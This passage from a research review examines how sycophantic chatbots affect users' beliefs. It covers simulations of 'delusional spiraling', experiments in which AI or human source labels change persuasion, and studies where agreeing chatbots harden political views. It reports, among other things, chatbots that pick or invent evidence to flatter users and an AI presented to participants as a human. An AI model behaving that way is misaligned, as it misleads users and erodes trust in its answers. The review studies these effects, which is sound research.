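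| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever unmodified GPT-5.1 chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically but no instructions about which sequences to show. Of the participants who used it, 11.8 percent found the rule, so praise alone does not seem to have kept users of the ordinary chatbot from finding it. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 points when the sequences contradicted it.

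The figures for random sequences call for some caution because about 16 percent of people in that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose sequences fitted their guess. The difference in discovery rates between fitting and contradicting sequences could be due to chance (p = 0.143). The experiment also didn't test the model's central assumption that people treat the chatbot's examples as independent evidence.

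The model predicts that people new to chatbots will become more certain without making any progress. It does not account for users who suspect that the chatbot is choosing its examples to please them. People new to a topic are especially at risk, because they may become certain of a hypothesis they adopted on very little evidence.

### Spirals, and users who know about sycophancy

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations and included users who suspect sycophancy. The simulated user starts out undecided about a claim that is true. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply gives one of these pieces at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever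 evidence best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever a user became at least 99 percent confident that the claim was false.

Users who believed the chatbot was impartial almost never spiralled when it was impartial. The rate of spiralling was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50 percent when every reply was. In that last case, the replies had no connection to the facts, and users tended to end up with whichever opinion they had stated first.

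Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helped but did not solve the problem. In the simulation, an impartial reply supports the falsehood 40 percent of the time. If the user believes the falsehood and the chatbot looks for a true fact to support it, at least one of the two pieces of evidence will do so 64 percent of the time. Once more than about 42 percent of replies are sycophantic, a user who keeps stating the falsehood will receive more support for it than contradiction, even though every reply is accurate. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite measurements from 2025 in which 50 to 70 percent of replies were sycophantic.

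Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was along the way, did far better. But when 10 to 50 percent of its replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent the rate fell, because they noticed the sycophancy, stopped learning from the chatbot and stayed undecided. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled them more than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

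The "ideal Bayesians" in the title of Chandra and colleagues' paper include two very different kinds of user. A user who wrongly believes the chatbot is impartial can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still reach a badly wrong conclusion. A user who starts undecided and has accurate expectations about the chatbot has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 percent confident of a falsehood. This limit follows from Bayes' rule and holds on average over the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small rate of false confidence affects many people when a billion use chatbots.

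This model predicts far more spirals among people new to chatbots than among people who expect sycophancy. Knowing the topic also helps, because users who start out leaning toward the truth spiral less often.

### Can users correct for the tilt?

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a chatbot that knows more than the user and whose objective is both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. It therefore tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Users who underestimate the incentive to please them mistake the tilt for information, so their political preferences distort their beliefs about facts, which leads to polarization. Users who expect the tilt can filter out the predictable part of it, but they still learn less than they could because the chatbot's messages depend less on the facts.

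In this model, people new to a topic also get worse advice, since better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted answers. The distortion matters most when what people would like to believe differs from what they do believe. For example, a supporter of postal voting who hopes it is secure but has begun to suspect it isn't might change their mind. A chatbot that says what people hope to hear could do the most harm to someone in this position.

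Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic. In their model, two users lean in opposite directions. The chatbot has an imperfect signal of the best answer and shifts its message toward each user's leaning by an amount β. Users don't know β exactly, but they know its average and subtract that from what they hear. Advice then changes the gap between the two users by

w × [2 × (β − expected β) − initial gap]

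where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight users give to advice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user's answer is +3 and the other's is −3, that w is 0.5, and that the chatbot shifts its message by 2 points toward each of them. If both users expect a shift of 2, the gap shrinks from 6 to 3, as it would if the chatbot didn't lean. If they expect no shift, the gap shrinks only to 5. It grows only if users underestimate the shift by more than half the initial gap, here 3 points.

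People new to chatbots should therefore converge less than experienced users, but still converge in many cases. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI tools less than once a week did converge less, though they may differ from frequent users in other ways. People new to a topic have vaguer initial beliefs, so they give the chatbot's message more weight. That helps them if they expect the chatbot's tilt, but otherwise it hurts them.

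These models disagree largely because they assume different kinds of bias. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot adds a constant amount to its answer, so a user who knows the amount can subtract it and recover the unbiased answer. With the source that agrees automatically three times in four, a user who knows about the bias still can't work out what the source would otherwise have answered. Similarly, someone who realises that a chatbot mentions only favourable facts about postal voting still doesn't know the unfavourable ones. They can avoid becoming too sure, but they have to look elsewhere for a reason to change their mind.

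The models also differ in how often the user's belief can influence the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's users receive only one message, so their beliefs can't affect a later one, as they do in the other simulations, where the exchange is repeated. A quick question may be closer to their model, and a long conversation about a cherished theory closer to Chandra and colleagues'.

People must also notice the tilt to correct for it. In the study of 50 topics, at least half of the people who chatted rated the chatbot at or above the midpoint of a sycophancy scale, although it was instructed to oppose them. Many users are evidently suspicious, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether they discounted what the chatbot said by the right amount.

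### Agreement, trust and checking

Agreement can also make a source seem knowledgeable. Suppose the supporter, still 70 percent sure about turnout, thinks a source is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90 percent of the time or someone who is guessing. The supporter should expect an expert to agree 66 percent of the time and a guesser 50 percent, so agreement raises the chance that the source is an expert from 50 to about 57 percent. This reasoning is sound if the source is independent, but if the source always agrees, its agreement is no evidence of expertise. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) reviews an earlier model by Gentzkow and colleagues in which people judge sources by whether they agree with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, people come to trust like-minded sources too much.

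Cheng and Reshidi's model shows how users' checking habits could encourage sycophancy. In the model, a company wants its chatbot to seem as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. The user knows how the company has set the chatbot to answer, but not how much the chatbot knows about the topic. The user can sometimes check an answer against the truth. The company doesn't benefit directly when the chatbot agrees with the user.

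If the user checks every answer equally often, the company does best by making the chatbot exaggerate, because a well-informed source departs further from what the user already believes. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic, meaning closer to the user's opinion than the chatbot's own evidence warrants. The model has no naive users, so its results don't cover people who are new to chatbots. It also doesn't show that companies reason this way. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train chatbots on ratings from people who like agreement.

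Still, the habit it describes resembles one that Clark and colleagues found in readers of written messages, who examined an argument less when they expected an expert to support their view. Suppose our supporter checks the chatbot's claims about postal voting only when they are unwelcome. A company could then make its chatbot look more reliable by having it agree more often, and each agreement would be weaker evidence that the supporter is right.

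## How human and AI partners influence people differently

Earlier studies of debates between people had led Zhu and colleagues to expect the opposite of what they found, so they suspected that argument works differently with an AI. But classroom debates differ from their chatbot task in many ways besides the partner. Experiments that change only the source label, meaning what participants are told about who or what wrote a message, provide a cleaner comparison. These experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an AI label makes a message more persuasive, and in nearly all of them the AI argues against the participant.

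### Debates between people

Classroom debates may simply make students more attached to the opinions they defend. In 1999 the psychologists Budesheim and Lundquist tested this objection by randomly assigning students in three courses to argue for or against their own opinion. *In-Class Debates* (Kennedy, 2007) reports that the study involved 72 psychology students at Creighton University. Those who defended their own opinion almost always kept it, while those who argued the other side were more likely to change their minds. In the audience, only 52 percent kept their original position. Defending their own view seems to have made students less likely to be persuaded by arguments that changed many of their classmates' minds.

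De Conti's *Debate as an Educational Tool* (2013) reports an exploratory survey of 63 debaters that looked at confidence as well as positions. In the survey, debating generally strengthened people's confidence in their opinions, but arguing the other side weakened it significantly. Many debating formats make students argue both sides of the same question in turn, and De Conti expects this to moderate their views.

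Arguing for an assigned position can shift people's opinions a lot. Lilly (2012), in *Assigned Positions for In-Class Debates Influence Student Opinions*, polled students on an environmental science course about topics such as biofuels and organic farming, then assigned them sides regardless of their answers. Every student researched and summarized both sides but argued only one in class. Among the 90 students with complete data, 41 percent agreed with their assigned side before the debate and 77 percent agreed with it a week afterwards. Of those who changed their answer, 84 percent moved to the side they had argued. The study had no comparison group without a debate, but random changes of opinion would not have favored the assigned side so consistently.

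Based on results like these, Zhu and colleagues wrongly predicted that arguing the other side would do more good. They also expected the combative debate format to backfire among people arguing their own side, by making them fend off challenges to their opinions. But whether the chatbot debated or discussed made no significant difference for these people.

The student debates that Gamba and colleagues ran through an anonymous chat window are closer to the Saarland task, which also used typed conversation about contested issues. On a five-point scale, students who argued the other side moved 0.42 points further toward the opposing position than students who argued their own side (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.67). The opposite happened at Saarland, where people who argued their own side moved further.

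One obvious reason human and AI partners influence people differently is the quality of their arguments. A student defending an opinion hears different arguments from a classmate than from a language model, and could concede more to the better ones without treating an AI any differently from a person.

Preparation also differed. Gamba and colleagues gave their debaters 25 minutes to write out arguments before the chat began. Lilly's students had a week, then spent three sessions of 15 to 20 minutes planning with teammates who were all arguing the same side. They heard the opposing team's points from one speaker at a time, usually for less than a minute. By the time anyone defended their original opinion, they had spent far longer building the case against it. Like the tournament debaters described earlier, these students had prepared more than the Saarland participants.

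Gamba and colleagues found some evidence that this preparation matters more than the exchange. Students whose arguments judges rated best did not change more than the others, and one debating partner's change was essentially uncorrelated with the other's. The researchers suggest that the effects came from preparing and reflecting rather than from performing well.

In Gamba and colleagues' study, students who had argued the other side in a debate still felt warmer toward opponents about two weeks later, while the warmth had faded among those who had only written. There were too few writers to establish that the two groups differed. Kennedy describes a 1985 study by Johnson and Johnson in which 11- and 12-year-olds changed their minds more often after debating controversial issues with others than after studying them alone. Human partners therefore do not reliably discourage people from reconsidering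 their views, and sometimes they seem to help. These findings do not show, however, that a human partner who defends someone's real opinion is harmless.

### Opponents and allies in conversation

Outside the classroom, people usually express their own views. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) argue that conversations between supporters of opposing parties can reduce their dislike of each other. Jona de Jong found in 2024 that such conversations reduced polarization between British voters, but less so when the two people disagreed.

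CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment that compared conversations across party lines with conversations between supporters of the same party. People enjoyed both equally. Those who talked with someone from the other party became less hostile to that party, and still were three months later. But they learned slightly less than those who talked with someone from their own, partly because partisans were sceptical of what the other side told them.

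Talking to a real opponent and finding them reasonable gives the supporter of postal voting evidence that the people they dislike can be reasonable. A chatbot playing an opponent gives no such evidence, because it isn't one of those people. This may be one reason the warmth Saarland participants gained did not carry over to a new topic two weeks later, although the change of topic could also explain it.

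The other half of the finding, that people take in more from allies, is less welcome, because people who lean the same way tend to lean further after discussing an issue together. Social psychologists have known this since the 1960s. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each drawn from a single city. Afterwards the Boulder residents were more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even when they answered privately.

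This has two standard explanations. In a group that mostly favours postal voting, members will mostly hear arguments for it, and each is likely to hear some they had not thought of. People also care how they compare with the others, and may take a firmer position once they discover that everyone else is at least as committed.

So human agreement can also discourage people from reconsidering a view, and the Saarland explanation could apply to human partners as well as AI ones. An AI could supply the one-sided arguments even more efficiently than a group of friends, because it can produce them indefinitely. It is less clear that an AI could exert the social pressure, since few people would worry that a chatbot will think less of them for wavering on postal voting.

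### Arguing back

When someone contradicts a supporter of postal voting, the supporter usually answers with another reason for supporting it. Giving these reasons reminds them why they hold the view, which makes them harder to persuade. If they argued back less often with an AI, the AI would be more persuasive than a person with the same arguments.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, using fewer words like "but" and "however" and giving fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more easily persuaded.

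The researchers' explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind, and think an AI's mind can't be changed. Arguing with it therefore seems a waste of effort. Three further results fit this account:

- When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, they argued with it more, and its advantage shrank.
- The same happened when people had an explicit goal of persuading their partner.
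- When people read a one-way message that they could not answer, the AI had no advantage.

The first of these is the strongest evidence because it changes the belief that is supposed to cause the effect. The third is consistent with the idea that arguing back matters, but reading a message differs from having a conversation in many other ways.

The belief is often wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' study of 50 topics, described earlier, the chatbot changed its rating more than the people arguing with it changed theirs.

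This advantage should have been small in the Saarland study, because everyone had instructions to argue and some participants could earn money by persuading the chatbot, which also implied that it could be persuaded. If Tomaino and Jung are right, participants who defended their own view should have resisted the chatbot about as much as they would have resisted a person. Their views softened anyway, which again suggests that they were responding to the chatbot's arguments.

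### Does an AI seem neutral?

People may also accept an opposing message more readily from an AI because they don't suspect it of taking sides. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) tested this in four experiments with about 2,100 people in total. In each, everyone read the same message opposing their view, and only the supposed source differed.

In the first two experiments, the message was about universal healthcare. Participants thought it came from either ChatGPT or a human (another participant in one experiment and an expert on the topic in the other).

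| How participants rated the source | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Trying to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

People rated ChatGPT as more informative than even the expert. The ratings differed most on how much the source seemed to be trying to persuade them. An expert who argues for a policy presumably wants something, whereas ChatGPT may seem to be only answering a question.

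The other two experiments measured how this impression affected people's responses to messages. Participants were more receptive to a message about vaccination when they thought it came from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, than when they thought it came from a social media influencer. They were also more willing to share the message and look for more information. After a message about gun control, they felt warmer toward people on the other side if the source was PaLM 2, another Google model, rather than an advocacy group (40.5 versus 36.0 on a feeling thermometer).

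An AI can easily seem more neutral than an influencer or advocacy group. These results therefore show that people prefer an AI to a source with an obvious agenda, but not that they prefer it to an ordinary person. People can also be receptive to a message without changing their attitude, and *Receptive to AI* offers only preliminary evidence that the AI label changed anyone's attitude.

### When the human label works better

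In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to help but found the reverse. They recruited people in the US and Britain with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Most then debated the theory for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.0, which tried to talk them out of it. A control group chatted with the model about the fire service.

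The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI. They told others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and made this more believable with delays, occasional spelling mistakes and office hours. The model had the same instructions in both groups, and a second copy of it rewrote every reply to sound human.

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points among people who thought their partner was human, nearly twice the drop of about 7 points among those who knew it was an AI. In the control group, confidence rose by nearly 1 point. It made no difference which of the three human roles the researchers used.

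Participants also saw the partner as less neutral when they knew it was an AI (d = 0.52) and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. Lu and colleagues reported the opposite impressions. Participants argued back slightly more when they knew the partner was an AI, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

According to the researchers' mediation analysis, lower perceived neutrality could account for much of the AI label's disadvantage. But they asked participants about neutrality after the debate. People who had just changed their minds may have been more likely to judge their partner fair than people who hadn't, so the difference in persuasion could have produced the difference in ratings.

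Another weakness of the experiment is that Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those who had received the human label. The people who remained may have been more trusting and easier to persuade. In the worst case, where none of the 87 changed their minds, the average drop with the human label would be just under 9 points, compared with 7 for the AI label, a difference small enough to be chance. The exclusions could therefore have created much of the human label's advantage, but they are unlikely to be hiding an advantage for the AI label.

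### Experiments that found no difference

Boissin, Costello and colleagues had already tried almost the same procedure in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), letting participants discuss any conspiracy theory. Ballot and colleagues report that the conversations worked equally well whichever label people saw.

A larger experiment reached the same result with written messages about policy. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest read nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support for the policies by 9.74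 points on a 100-point scale.

Messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive than those with the human label, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so the true difference could be zero. These data are hard to reconcile with an AI advantage of more than about a tenth of the average effect, or with a disadvantage proportionally as large as the one Ballot and colleagues found. People's confidence in their opinions also did not differ significantly between labels.

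About 92 percent of those who saw a label believed it. When the researchers excluded the people who didn't, the AI's disadvantage grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). Older people responded less to the AI label than to the human one, but the researchers found no such difference by party, education or experience with AI.

### A warning of bias

All these experiments rely on what people already think about AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed what participants thought about it. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that trade deficits shrink national wealth. Each participant discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1 for three rounds, and the model tried to correct it.

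Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest one. The strongest warning therefore cut persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40).

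The warning also made complete reversals less common. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 34 percent of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest one.

People wrote and argued more after the warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison had considered whether people would dismiss the model's responses because of the warning, without weighing them, but found little sign of this. Suspecting bias seems to have given people a reason to argue, just as believing that an AI can be persuaded did for Tomaino and Jung's participants.

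Even the strongest warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by less than half. An AI is more persuasive when people see it as neutral, but much of the effect must have come from the model's arguments.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments that compare an AI label with a human one differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Format | Supposed human source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | one message | another participant, an expert, an influencer or an advocacy group | AI seemed less biased, and people were more receptive to it than to an influencer or advocacy group |
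| Tomaino and Jung | conversation | a person | AI persuaded more |
| Gallegos and colleagues | one message | a policy expert | no reliable difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | conversation | a person | no reliable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | conversation | a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker | human persuaded more |

Ballot and colleagues think their topic, vaccination, may explain why their result differs from Boissin's. People care about their health, and earlier studies had found that they trust medical advice less when it is labeled as coming from an AI. In the experiment on which both studies are based, only about 8 percent of the conspiracy theories concerned health, and the most common one was about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. But Lu and colleagues also studied vaccination, and they found people more receptive to Bard than to an influencer. So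 health topics don't always put an AI at a disadvantage, though they may among people who already distrust vaccines.

Attitudes to AI may also have changed over time. Google renamed Bard in early 2024, so Lu and colleagues probably collected those data before then. Gallegos and colleagues collected theirs in 2024, and Ballot and colleagues used a model that Anthropic released in 2025. The AI label was an advantage in the first study, made no difference in the second and was a disadvantage in the third. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage may have made people warier. This is plausible, because a single short message in the bias-warning experiment made people more suspicious and harder to persuade. But the three studies differ in too many other ways to establish a trend, and Tomaino and Jung's results, published in 2026, don't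 fit the pattern.

The format explains only some of the results. If an AI's advantage comes from people not arguing back, it should appear in conversations and disappear in one-way messages. The policy messages fit this pattern, since people couldn't answer them and the label made no difference. The two experiments on conspiracy theories do not fit it, because both used conversations and the AI had no advantage in either. Perhaps people defending a conspiracy theory they believe will argue with anyone.

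The choice of human source looks at least as important as any of these. An AI may seem neutral compared with an advocacy group but partisan compared with a trainee social worker, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed. When Gallegos and colleagues described both sources as experts on US policy, the difference nearly vanished. *Receptive to AI* doesn't fit this account well, because its participants rated ChatGPT as less biased than both an expert and a fellow participant. But they were rating the source, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political content don't necessarily match how much it persuades them. An experiment in which an AI, an advocate and a disinterested stranger delivered the same message could settle the question.

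### When the AI takes the user's side

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI opposed the participant, but the Saarland explanation is about an AI that supports them. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the mechanisms rather than findings.

The first mechanism is the tendency to argue back less with a chatbot. If a supporter of postal voting states their view and the chatbot agrees, there is nothing to argue about, so this tendency gives no reason to expect an AI ally to have more influence than a human one. It would matter in the Saarland task, because there the supporter argues against postal voting. Every objection they think of is a reason to doubt their own view, and they may think of fewer if they believe the chatbot won't change its position. They would then persuade themselves less than they would with a human partner, because the chatbot seems stubborn rather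 than because it seems knowledgeable.

Telling people to argue should weaken this effect, and so should offering them a bonus for persuading the chatbot. In the Saarland study, the bonus was associated with higher state empathy among people arguing the other side. It also raised critical reflection in the debates, whichever side people argued (d = 0.70). People may try harder when persuading the chatbot seems possible, but both results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that people try harder for money.

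Perceived neutrality leads to a different prediction, that an AI people see as neutral and well informed should discourage them from reconsidering more than a human ally does. Suppose a supporter of postal voting hears the same defence of it from a campaigner and from a chatbot. The supporter knows the campaigner would defend it anyway, but if they believe the chatbot is impartial, its support will seem like evidence. They may also check its arguments less, as readers did when Clark and colleagues led them to expect a competent ally. This prediction is the closest to the Saarland explanation.

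If people see AI as less neutral than a person, as Ballot and colleagues found, the prediction reverses, and the chatbot's support should reassure them less than a stranger's would. But participants in that experiment rated the AI after it had contradicted them for three rounds. In other experiments, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. So the supporter might well consider a chatbot neutral as long as it defends postal voting, whatever they would have thought of it if it had argued against them. They might also see a human ally as more neutral for agreeing, and it isn't known whether this effect would be larger for the chatbot or the person.

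Which way people think an AI leans also matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants that a model correcting them was biased against their party, which gave them a reason to discount it. The same warning could make people trust a model more when it supports them. A Democrat who believes that a chatbot favours Republicans may conclude that the case for postal voting is strong if the chatbot defends it, while a Democrat who thinks it favours Democrats has a reason to discount the same defence. If AI systems gain a reputation for leaning left, their agreement could reassure conservatives more than liberals, even though their objections would persuade conservatives less.

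Finally, an AI's support may carry less social pressure than agreement from other people. Members of a like-minded group gain approval by agreeing and risk losing it by wavering. If that pressure causes much of the group's movement toward more extreme views, a chatbot that agrees should push people less than the group does, but it could push them just as far if one-sided arguments are the main cause.

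Researchers could test several of these predictions by repeating the Saarland task and telling half of the participants that their chatbot partner was another person. Both groups would get replies from the same model with the same instructions, so differences in speed or eloquence could not explain the result. If about a third of people saw through the deception, as in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the researchers would need to keep them in the main analysis, because excluding them would again bias the comparison towards whatever works on trusting people.

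## Do agreeing chatbots harden views? The direct tests

Several research groups have tested chatbots that agree with the user. In most of these experiments, people state their own opinion and the chatbot supports it. This is closer to everyday use than the Saarland task, where people attack their own opinion while the chatbot defends it. If an AI's agreement is enough to make people keep their views, it should have that effect in these experiments too.

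Of six such studies, two report that agreement hardened people's views, and four found little or no sign of it. Much of this conflict arises because the studies compared the agreeing chatbot with very different things, from a critical chatbot to no conversation at all.

### Quarrels with other people

The largest effects concern personal conflicts. For two of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues took disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In another, participants discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated,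 from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
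| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each effect in the table is the average rating after an affirming reply minus the average rating after a critical one. Participants' letters to the other person showed a similar difference, with 75 percent containing an apology or admission of fault after a critical reply and 50 percent after an affirming one.

Even in the live chat, where the effects were smallest, the difference was a whole point on a seven-point scale, which is a lot for one conversation. The chatbot told half the participants they were right and the other half they were wrong. The published figures imply that the first group rated themselves at about 5.2 and the second at about 4.2, but not how either group would have rated themselves without the chatbot. As with any comparison between a supporting and an opposing AI, either message could have caused the difference.

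A neutral chatbot might not have settled this, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that received no advice would have been more useful.

The experiments show that people who hear they are right end up less ready to reconsider than people who hear criticism. So a supporter of postal voting who consults an agreeable chatbot instead of a critical friend could miss a chance to doubt their view. The Saarland explanation is a stronger claim, that the chatbot's support leaves people less open than they would have been on their own.

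Cheng and colleagues also analyzed the replies and found that affirming ones were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This resembles the Saarland finding about empathy, since people who hear only about their own side have less to help them understand the other side. But the analysis was exploratory and didn't measure what readers understood.

### Two experiments on political views

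*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions* lacked a neutral comparison, but *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, had one. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In one experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. There were four versions of the conversation:

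- The chatbot had instructions to validate the participant's perspective.
- It had instructions to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- It discussed gun control without special instructions.
- It talked about owning dogs and cats.

A further experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control conversation about pets did. The two chatbots therefore differed by about 5 points in extremity, and agreement and disagreement each caused about half of that gap. Rathje and colleagues could separate the two effects because they included the control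 conversation.

These results are the best evidence that an agreeing chatbot can make political views both more extreme and more certain. However, the effects are small, and the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had expected it to. Views seem to harden only when the chatbot has been told to validate them. The Saarland chatbot was also told to take a side, so it is more comparable to the validating chatbot than to the one without special instructions.

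In another experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested why agreement hardens views. GPT-5, Claude or Gemini either agreed or disagreed with each participant, with or without supplying facts. People ended up with more extreme attitudes after an agreeing chatbot than after a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed people's attitudes. In the number puzzle from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, too, the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise.

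*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, by Semra Sevi and Can Mekik, reports an experiment with a similar design but a different result. GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people and tried to strengthen or weaken their views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. A comparison group among them had a non-political conversation instead. The attempts to weaken views made people less confident in them, and they were still less confident up to 21 days later. The experiment found no evidence that the attempts to strengthen views made people more confident.

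*AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, a conference version of this work by Sevi and Mekik, reports an average loss of confidence of about 4 percentage points after three rounds of conversation. They call the effects modest and describe the asymmetry more cautiously, writing that GPT-4 "more reliably" reduced confidence than strengthened it. Only 1,293 people took part in both waves of the survey, so the finding that the effect lasted probably rests on about two thirds of the sample.

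The two versions describe the comparison group differently. In the conference version, GPT-4 discussed these people's views neutrally, while in the other it talked with them about something non-political. This matters because even a neutral discussion of housing policy might make someone more or less sure of their opinion.

Could Sevi and Mekik simply have missed a small increase in confidence? Assume that they split their sample into three equal groups of 656, and that individual changes in confidence had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is an invented but plausible figure. The standard error of the difference between two groups would then be

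20 × √(2/656) ≈ 1.1 points

and the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of about 3.1 points (2.8 × 1.1). An increase of 4 points, like the one that Rathje and colleagues found, would probably have shown up, while one of 1 or 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed. To establish that weakening works better than strengthening, one would also have to compare the sizes of the two effects directly, for the reason given earlier about significant and non-significant results.

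The comparison groups were too similar to explain why the two studies disagree about certainty. The studies also used different models, instructions and issues, which may explain the disagreement. If views harden because of one-sided facts, as Rathje and colleagues' results suggest, GPT-4 may have offered fewer of them, or people may already have known the ones it offered. Counting the facts in both sets of transcripts would help to settle this.

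### Compared with no chatbot

Of these researchers, only Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeing chatbot with no conversation. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30. For about a third of them, participants stated a leaning and then went straight to their final choice. For the rest, they chatted in between for up to four minutes with either the ordinary chatbot or the more sycophantic version described earlier.

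The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned opposite ways. If a chatbot pushes everyone further in the direction they already lean, the gap should widen.

| Before the final choice | Gap between people who leaned in opposite directions |
|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 standard deviations |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only widening that was even marginally significant (p = 0.054) was in a task where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

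When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 percent wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people's views further apart.

The chatbot probably brought people's views closer together by giving them useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, people moved 0.12 standard deviations closer to it after talking with the ordinary chatbot. Most of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, but some of the others may have been new to the user.

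The gap with the more sycophantic chatbot was almost the same as with no chat. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.10 standard deviations narrower to 0.04 wider, so if this chatbot pushed people apart at all, it did so only slightly. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider than with the ordinary chatbot, but that was because the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap and the sycophantic one did not. Without the no-chat group for comparison, the difference would have looked like evidence that sycophancy drives people apart.

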